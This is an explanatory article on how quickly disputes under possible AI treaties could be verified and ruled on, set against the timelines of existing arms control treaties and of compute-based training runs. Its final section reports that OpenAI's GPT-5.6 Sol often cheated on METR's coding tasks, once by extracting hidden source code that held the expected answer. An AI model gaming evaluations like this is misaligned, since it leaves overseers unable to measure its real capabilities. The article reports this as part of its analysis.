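# Verification and dispute timelines in AI treaties, and the pressure to act alone before a deadline

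## Why would time be a problem for an AI treaty?

International agreements that limit weapons or dangerous materials usually include a procedure for suspected violations. One party notices something, asks about it, perhaps sends inspectors, and waits while some body decides whether the other party broke the rules. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would need such a procedure too, and it would have to be quick, because the accused party could finish the forbidden work before the decision. A party that expects the ruling to come too late has a reason to act on its own without waiting for it.

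In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size. On 10 April, satellite pictures and intercepted messages lead A's intelligence service to suspect that B has been secretly training such a system since about 1 March and will finish around 29 June. Inspectors could reach the site by early May. Experts would then have to interpret the findings, and the treaty's council would have to vote, which A's lawyers expect it to do on 9 July. By then B would have had the finished system for about ten days, so A has to choose between waiting for the vote and acting in April.

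### What A and B agreed to limit

Developers build an AI model by training it, which means having computers process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training the most capable models takes many chips working together for a long time. The end of training matters so much to A because B then has the weights in a file, which it can copy and move, whereas a reactor stays where B built it.

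Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The familiar kind is a public product release, but a government can also deploy a model inside an army or a research laboratory without announcing it.

Both activities run on AI chips, specialised processors that analysts often count in H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100). A limit usually takes the form of a compute threshold, a ceiling on the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations by a computer). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the threshold as a stand-in for a rule aimed at dangerous development itself. They would prefer such a rule, but think the field understands AI safety too poorly for it to be easy to discuss. A threshold also limits the size of a run but not its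 length, so with twice as many chips, B could reach the same total in roughly half the time.

### From suspicion to response

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. When a party finds something suspicious, a dispute begins and goes through a fairly standard series of stages.

A state first has to detect a violation. It can use its national technical means, the treaty term for its own monitoring from outside, such as satellites and signals collection, or it can rely on informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons. For AI, Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could reliably find hidden data centres. They would rather track chips from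 the factory onwards, since the supply chain is narrow. Even then, a state could miss a large training run split across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, because each building might seem harmless on its own.

A then asks B for an explanation. This lets B clear itself easily if it is innocent, but gives it some extra days if it is guilty. It also requires B to take part. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a joint commission that decided compliance questions by consensus. In January 2023 the US State Department complained that Russia had not met with the commission since October 2021. With AI, even an honest state may struggle to prove its innocence. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it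 is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

If the answer does not satisfy A, inspectors go to the site for a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice where a party suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for these inspections, and the suspected state has no right to refuse them. Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips and set up cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think they could begin immediately if governments let them in.

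Counting chips does not show what they have computed, though, and the same chips can be used to train a model or to run it for users. So the evidence needs expert review. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of its jobs, verifiers re-run some of them on computers that both sides trust, and everyone then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. They regard computers that both sides trust as "a tall order", and they expect it would be difficult to guess a chip's task from outside signs such as its power consumption. The inspected state will also worry about its secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information.

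The findings then go to people with the authority to rule on them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to a board of 35 states. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but the board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or turn to military action. Each member state must put sanctions into effect at home before they work. So even after a clear ruling against B, time would pass before B faced any consequences.

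### The time condition

Whether A can safely wait depends on two quantities. Procedure time is the number of days from first suspicion to a ruling that others can act on, including clarification, inspection, expert review and decision. Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from permitted activity to the result the agreement is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear policy, where that result is usually enough material for a bomb. For A and B, it is a finished model above the threshold.

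The procedure can protect A only if it ends, with time left to respond, before the harm becomes irreversible. Write *d* for the days that B's run goes unnoticed, *P* for procedure time, *R* for the days a response needs to take effect, and *T* for breakout time. Then the condition is

*d* + *P* + *R* < *T*

In the invented case, *T* is 120 days, from 1 March to 29 June. The other side of the inequality looks like this:

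| Step | Days | Ends on |
|---|---|---|
| B's run goes unnoticed (*d*) | 40 | 10 April |
| Clarification | 10 | 20 April |
| Inspection | 25 | 15 May |
| Expert review | 40 | 24 June |
| Ruling | 15 | 9 July |
| Response takes effect (*R*) | 20 | 29 July |

The total is 150 days, so the response comes a month late. Even if the council voted on the day the experts reported, the response would still come 15 days after the end of the run. For the response to come in time, the procedure would have to take less than 60 days instead of 90, A would have to notice the run within its first ten days, or something would have to slow B down. An interim measure, a temporary order or restriction that applies while a dispute is undecided, could slow B down if B obeyed it.

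A's position is worse than the table suggests, because A can only estimate *d* and *T*. It knows when its suspicion began, but it has to guess when the run began and how many chips B is using, and B has little reason to tell it.

Meeting the condition is also only a minimum. A ruling that arrives in good time achieves nothing if no one enforces it.

A would arguably have longer than *T* if outsiders could still lock up or destroy a finished model that nobody has used, because the harm would become irreversible only when B deployed it. But A would need to be confident that B had handed over the only copy. A rule against deployment alone would have the same weakness, since B could lawfully hold the finished model and start using it very quickly.

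### Acting alone, and against which date

Unilateral action is a step a state takes without waiting for the agreed procedure. State A has three broad choices, and each affects the dispute differently.

A can enforce the agreement alone, with sanctions, sabotage or force against B. This is the only choice aimed at stopping B's run. If A's suspicion is wrong, it is also the choice that most harms an innocent party.

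A can also breach the agreement first by starting its own forbidden run while remaining a party. This does not affect B's project, and A hopes only to avoid being behind when both finish. States have breached security agreements secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and openly, as Iran did when it cut back its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal.

A's remaining choice is to withdraw. This ends A's own obligations, usually after a notice period, and does nothing to B in the meantime. If the notice period is longer than the time A thinks it has, leaving lawfully is of little use, and A will be more tempted to breach the treaty.

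Real cases often mix these categories. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and then reimposed sanctions, although according to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports at first still showed Iran in compliance. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 doesn't fit neatly into any category, because inspections had already stopped but Russia said it would keep observing the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems.

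Governments also face different kinds of deadlines. A deployment deadline is the date by which the suspected system would be in use, after which stopping it is much harder or impossible. This date depends on B's engineering rather than on negotiation, and A can only estimate it. An implementation deadline is a date set by an agreement or law on which a duty, limit or remedy begins or ends, so every party can read it in advance. In a recent US example, several companies have promised the White House that they will have minimum standards for their internal controls over AI by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A deployment deadline puts pressure on the party that suspects a violation, while an implementation deadline can put pressure on any party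 whose plans fall on the wrong side of the date, even one that suspects nobody.

### What exists in December 2026

No international AI instrument known to be in force gives anyone a right to inspect or sets a deadline for a binding ruling on a dispute. The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature in September 2024.

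The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, the convention's waiting period would have delayed its start until 1 April 2027.

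Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that signing the convention already obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. It also uses the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law" for an agreement that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

If the convention were in force and A brought its complaint about B under it, A would probably fail at the outset. Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run could fall under any of these exceptions.

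If A got past them, Article 29 would oblige the two states to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, the members' regular meeting. The article sets no time limit, and the Conference, as Portfolio points out, is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. A party must first report on its own compliance within two years of joining, but it can leave on a little over three months' notice. In the time condition, *P* has no upper limit, so no breakout time is long enough to guarantee A a ruling. This is hardly a drafting error, since the convention is meant to protect human rights in the use of AI, not to stop a secret training run.

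The United States and China have only political understandings on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what these would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

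In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union urged the United Nations to consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Agreements with real inspection powers exist only as drafts. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the November summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

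## How long do inspections and disputes take under existing treaties?

Several real agreements set time limits for the same stages as the imaginary 90-day procedure in the case of A and B. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the shortest limits for getting inspectors into a suspected site. The treaty banning nuclear tests allows far longer for the inspection itself. Of the three agreements compared here, only the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also limits the time between a complaint and its consequences.

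### Chemical weapons

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other state has 10 days to answer. The convention urges states to try this first but does not require it, so a state in a hurry can go straight to a challenge inspection.

The request goes to the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, and to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that acts between full conferences. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Doing so takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, so a member that abstains in effect helps the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry.

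*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets time limits for inspecting a state accused of violating the treaty. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Within 36 hours, it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours over where the perimeter runs, so the state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the accused state agrees. After the inspection, a draft of the final report is due within 20 days and the final version within 30 days.

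These add up to about 38 days from the inspectors' arrival to the final report, or seven weeks if the accuser first waits 10 days for an explanation. The Council must review the report as soon as it receives it, but the convention sets no deadline for concluding whether anyone broke the rules.

The accused state may also protect its secrets during the inspection. The annex lets it cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden items are unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take air and soil samples from outside the fence, but in a data centre most of the evidence is on the computers. If an AI treaty copied this rule, B could log off the systems that A most wanted to examine, call them irrelevant, and leave the inspectors with little else to look at.

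### Nuclear tests

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives a state 48 hours to answer another's request for an explanation. A request for an on-site inspection must be based on data from the treaty's own sensor network, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both. This seems to rule out a request based only on a defector's testimony.

The accused state then has 72 hours to explain itself, and the treaty's Executive Council has to decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, or the preparations stop. This reverses the chemical convention's rule, so an abstention helps the accused. If the Council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

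Inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can stay much longer than chemical weapons inspectors. They have 60 days, which the treaty's Executive Council can extend by up to 70. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and can continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them within 72 hours of receiving it. The Council has no deadline for reviewing their final report. The treaty's general article on disputes sets no deadline either, although it lets the Council recommend one.

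The drafters could allow a long inspection because the inspectors would only have to find out whether a nuclear explosion had already happened and, if possible, who was responsible. They would need to arrive quickly because some evidence, such as aftershocks, fades. But no ruling could prevent the explosion, so a slow one would do the accuser relatively little harm. A's inspectors, by contrast, would arrive while B's training run was still going.

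Both treaties also discourage careless accusations. If the test-ban Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council. The chemical convention mentions only costs. These rules protect innocent states from harassment, but they give a state that suspects a violation a reason to wait for better evidence. In an AI dispute, waiting could use up days that state needs.

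### The Iran deal

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains its full text, including a procedure for sites that Iran had not declared. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that only the IAEA could start this procedure, so a suspicious government first had to persuade the agency. The IAEA would then ask Iran for an explanation, but Iran had no deadline to answer.

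If the answer did not satisfy the IAEA, it could request access, which started the 24-day limit. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight participants, had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or with at least five votes. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The participants were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the European Union, so the five Western members could outvote the others. After the United States left in 2018, the four remaining Western members no longer had the five votes needed.

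Critics thought 24 days was far too long. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasted the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" access that the outline of the deal had seemed to promise a few months earlier. The delay matters less for uranium, because uranium leaves traces. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that IAEA samples from three suspected sites in Iran all contained man-made uranium particles, which Iran struggled to explain. A training run may leave no comparable traces in the building. In 24 days B could copy the weights elsewhere, erase the records and switch the chips to ordinary work.

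A separate procedure covered complaints that a participant was breaking the deal. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider that opinion. If the complaining participant was still dissatisfied and regarded the problem as "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

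A notification started a process called snapback. The Security Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions, and if it did not adopt one, the old UN sanctions returned. A permanent member friendly to Iran could normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only help bring the old ones back, and the accusing state might have a veto itself. The process took up to 65 days from the complaint, unless the participants agreed to extend the early stages. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025.

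The negotiators achieved this speed by making the advisory board's opinion non-binding and letting the complaining state decide for itself whether the violation was serious enough. This gives an innocent state less protection. Iran also announced in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments.

### The limits side by side

| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | 2015 Iran deal |
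|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 10 days, optional | 48 hours, optional | No limit |
| Vote on the inspection | Within 12 hours; three-quarters needed to block | Within 96 hours; 30 of 51 needed to approve | Within 7 days, if Iran and the IAEA disagree; 5 of 8 needed |
| Inspectors get in | Within 108 hours of arrival | Arrive in the country within 6 days of the request | Within 24 days of the request |
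| Length of inspection | 84 hours | 60 days, plus up to 70 | No limit |
| Report | Final report 30 days after the inspection | Progress report 25 days after approval | No limit |
| Decision on the violation | No limit | No limit | No ruling; up to 35 days of talks, then 30 at the Security Council |

Suppose that the treaty between A and B had copied the chemical convention's time limits. A asks its question on 10 April, gets an answer by 20 April and requests an inspection the same day. With a day for travel, the inspection ends by 29 April and the final report arrives by 29 May. If the council rules at once and the response takes 20 days, B stops on 18 June, 11 days before the end of the run. These limits would be just short enough, provided that the council took less than 11 days to rule and the experts could make sense of a data centre's records within the month allowed for the report.

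The test-ban limits would be too long. Even if A requested an inspection on 10 April, a full 60-day inspection would end in mid-June, and the response would take effect in early July. Under the Iran deal's limits, 24 days for access and 65 for the complaint would last until 8 July, nine days after B had finished. This doesn't include the time for B's explanation or for analysing the evidence.

### Matching inspections to breakout time

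The IAEA bases its routine work at declared nuclear facilities on breakout time. It first sets a "significant quantity", the amount of material it thinks a state needs for one bomb. Baker gives the figures as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn that material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take about 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds of these materials would take one to three weeks, and plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months. Low-enriched or natural uranium would take roughly three to twelve months, because a state would have to enrich it further.

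The agency uses these estimates to set its timeliness goals, the periods within which it wants to detect that a significant quantity has gone missing. The goal is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of separated plutonium about once a month, while a yearly check may be acceptable for fresh fuel at an ordinary power station.

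This is a sensible way to divide inspectors' time, but the goals leave little margin. They cover only *d*, the time until someone notices, and not the time needed for the dispute or the response. With plutonium metal, a state could make the parts in 10 days, and the IAEA could detect the loss three weeks later and still meet its one-month goal. Baker also notes that some critics think the significant quantities are too high by a factor of two to eight. If they are right, a state could assemble enough material for a bomb without reaching the amount the goals apply to.

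The Iran deal's negotiators tried to lengthen the breakout time, *T*. American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year by limiting its centrifuges and uranium stock. With *T* at 365 days, the 89 days for access and complaint left about nine months for detection, explanation, laboratory work and a response, so a 24-day wait for access was tolerable.

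The margin did not last, because Iran openly expanded its nuclear activities after the United States left the deal and eventually enriched uranium to nearly weapons-grade levels. That cut the breakout time sharply, while the written procedure stayed the same length. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A procedure can therefore be fast enough when states sign an agreement and far too slow a few years later. This could happen to an AI treaty without any breach, if better chips or training methods let developers reach the same result faster.

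### How long disputes have taken in practice

States have used these procedures far less than the treaties allow. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that states do not make such requests when the violator has a great power as its patron. Accusing such a state strains diplomatic relations, however short the notice period is.

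After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for a challenge inspection. If it had asked the day after the attack, the treaty's time limits would have required Syria to let inspectors into a site by about 13 or 14 April, but the final report might not have come until mid-May. Even this timeline assumes Syrian cooperation. Nobody has tried the procedure, so the 108-hour limit doesn't show how a guilty government would behave.

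The test-ban treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and eight of them had not done so when Baker wrote. Its network of about 300 sensor stations already operates and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But until the treaty takes effect, no state can use it to demand an on-site inspection.

The longest of these disputes concerned the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the US government accused Russia of having secretly developed and flight-tested such a missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this. The treaty set up a joint commission where the two sides could discuss disputes, but no neutral body that could rule against either of them. In February 2019 the United States gave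 six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August, five years after the public accusation, with no finding that both governments accepted.

On-site inspection could do little by the time of the accusation. American inspectors had lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, but that arrangement had ended long before, and the treaty had only let inspectors visit declared facilities. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially its national technical means. If so, the United States probably knew enough to act years before it did. But it had no way to obtain a ruling that Russia or anyone else had to accept.

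### Who inspects, and what they have found

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors check each other in 95% of cases, and inspectors from an international institution do the work in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, the international share rises to 47.4%. The researchers think a neutral inspectorate is easier to coordinate and that states find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. That second advantage could also make a ruling easier to enforce.

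Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. For AI, the analysis proposes continuous monitoring of computing power as the main layer of verification, with on-site inspections as a backstop. This would mostly shorten *d*, the stage that has no time limit in any of the three agreements. The analysis was produced in a two-day research sprint, so its percentages are better evidence of what treaties have usually done than of what works.

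One of its findings also needs correcting, because Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996), a multilateral treaty, forbids its parties to interfere with national technical means. All ten clauses in the database that forbid such interference come from two-party treaties, and the authors infer that this protection would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. Drafters could use the CTBT clause as a precedent, though that treaty has never taken effect.

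Baker's review examines how often nuclear verification missed violations. In each of the three families of treaties he studied (against the spread of nuclear weapons, for limits on American and Russian arsenals, and against testing), the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but there were only a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, so the record partly reflects how rarely they were seriously challenged. The record also would not include violations that stayed secret.

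Weaker systems did much worse. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on declared facilities. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere, and the inspectors did not notice. Iraq came close to a bomb with a programme partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders discovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then obtained wider powers through an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice.

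Even with these powers, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Baker suggests that the IAEA adds credibility, because other governments may not believe an accusation that rests on one state's secret sources. A would face the same problem in April, when it might already be fairly sure about B but still need the inspectors to convince anyone else.

The record is weaker evidence about speed, since a system can detect every violation and still do so too late. In 2021, 132 states had both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any undeclared nuclear activity. The proportion had been about the same before the pandemic. In Syria, the agency concluded that a destroyed building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

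## How fast could an AI violation happen, and how fast could experts establish it?

In the hypothetical case, B had 120 days to finish its forbidden training run. How long a real state would need depends mostly on how many chips it has, and a short calculation can estimate it roughly. The time experts would need to establish what B had done is harder to estimate, because no international inspectorate for AI exists. The closest evidence comes from an outside evaluation of a new AI model in June 2026 and from a break-in by AI agents a few weeks later.

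### How long a training run takes

The length of a run is the total amount of arithmetic divided by the speed of the computers:

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

*C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips, and *s* is the top speed of one chip in operations per second. Utilisation, *u*, is the share of that top speed a chip reaches in practice.

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Parties could keep no more than 16 connected H100 chips outside monitored sites, so the draft includes a worked example of what someone could do with 16.

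An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8). Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% utilisation, which they describe as "realistic but optimistic". Each chip then does about 989 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 chips together do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the 16 chips perform 10²² operations (FLOP) in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

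The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters (groups of connected chips) and also shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find them.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
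| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably relatively easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

B's 120-day run would therefore take only about 100 H100s if the treaty's ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 10,000 if it were 10²⁶.

The fastest clusters are also the easiest to find. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would be slow enough for A to have some chance of noticing it and completing a dispute. But in a 10,000-chip data centre that A knows about, B could run permitted work for years and then pass the ceiling in little more than a day, and A would not know in advance when that would happen.

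No older treaty's inspection procedures could keep up with that. Within the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for access to a site, 10,000 chips could perform almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the run used 1,000 chips, inspectors could just about complete their visit before it ended, provided that A noticed the run on its first day. Their final report would come about a month later.

Real projects take longer than these minimum times. At 25% utilisation every figure in the table doubles, and large clusters tend to lose more time than small ones because chips wait for one another and faults interrupt the work. Developers also have to collect data, make trial runs, and refine the model after training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. By the same arithmetic,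 10,000 H100s running for three months would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 80 times the draft's ceiling.

Some violations could be quicker than the table suggests. Many existing models are above the ceiling, so the draft separately limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in under three hours.

### Crossing the ceiling without building anything dangerous

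A state that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the draft's rule, but it may not have built a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce one. They chose a low ceiling because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling.

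With 10,000 chips, B could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about three and a half days. This would violate the treaty, but it might only give B a model much like one already on the internet.

This complicates breakout time, the *T* in the time condition. The time to the legal ceiling is easy to calculate but may be only hours. A really cares about the time to a dangerous system, which nobody can calculate. If A treats the ceiling as its deadline, it will nearly always be too late, and it may use force over something harmless. If it waits for signs of real danger, it has no date to plan around. Under the draft, the parties are to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks). A therefore knows how it should interpret a violation, but it still doesn't know how many days it has left.

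The time needed to reach any given level of ability is also likely to shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a fixed level falls to a third each year as training methods improve. If that continued, a project that takes 117 days now would take 39 days in a year and 13 days in two years, on the same chips. A single invention can have a similar effect with little warning. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by about 7.2 times, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

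The draft tries to stop this by banning some AI research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, or if states evaded it, the ceiling on training runs would have to fall every year to hold AI capabilities to the same level. The estimate is based on past language models, so the rate could rise or fall.

### Building a data centre and copying a model

A state that has chips but nowhere to run them needs much longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI on data centres for the most advanced models. The fastest so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is due to take 12 months. Finke uses the shorter figure to propose that members give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, so that the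 remaining members wouldn't lose their lead while an outsider builds.

Both figures are for the fastest projects, so most states would take longer. But smaller sites could be quicker to build, and Finke warns that construction times may fall. Construction is easier to see from outside than computation. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks from their size, their power use and public reports, and that intelligence services could probably track sites as small as about 10,000 H100s.

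That sounds more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart did a year earlier, when they expressed doubts about finding secret data centres. The two views are compatible if it is easy to find big commercial sites but hard to find smaller ones that a government has set out to hide. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could undermine the search for chips on its own territory.

A newcomer would first have to spend four months building a data centre, which would leave enough time for a procedure as fast as the chemical convention's if someone recognised what was being built. The United States and China already have the data centres and would not face this delay, so there would be the least time to deal with a violation by the two states whose compliance matters most.

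Once B has finished training, copying the result takes almost no time. A large model may have a trillion weights. At one byte each, the file is one terabyte, and a connection of 25 gigabits a second (the speed above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster) would move it in just over five minutes. Publishing the file would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

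### What experts can establish about a finished model

Suppose A's complaint succeeds, B hands over its model, and the treaty's experts have to decide whether it is dangerous. They could measure the model's size in a moment, but they would have to test it to find out what it can do. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published the results of such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

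To estimate GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A model with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

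| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which the rival company Anthropic had released in February, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of anything METR had measured. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

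An international panel would have struggled to rule on this result. If a treaty banned models with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under one scoring method and violate the treaty under the others, and each side's lawyers could defend the method that suited them. More days of testing might have helped a little, but the main uncertainty was about what to count. Agreeing on a method in advance would not entirely solve this either. METR had a usual method and still didn't trust the result, because so many attempts at the hardest tasks involved cheating.

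METR did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. But it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This would be awkward in a treaty dispute, because the accused party would be supplying the scores.

The evaluation was also more cooperative than an inspection would be. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without some of its safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

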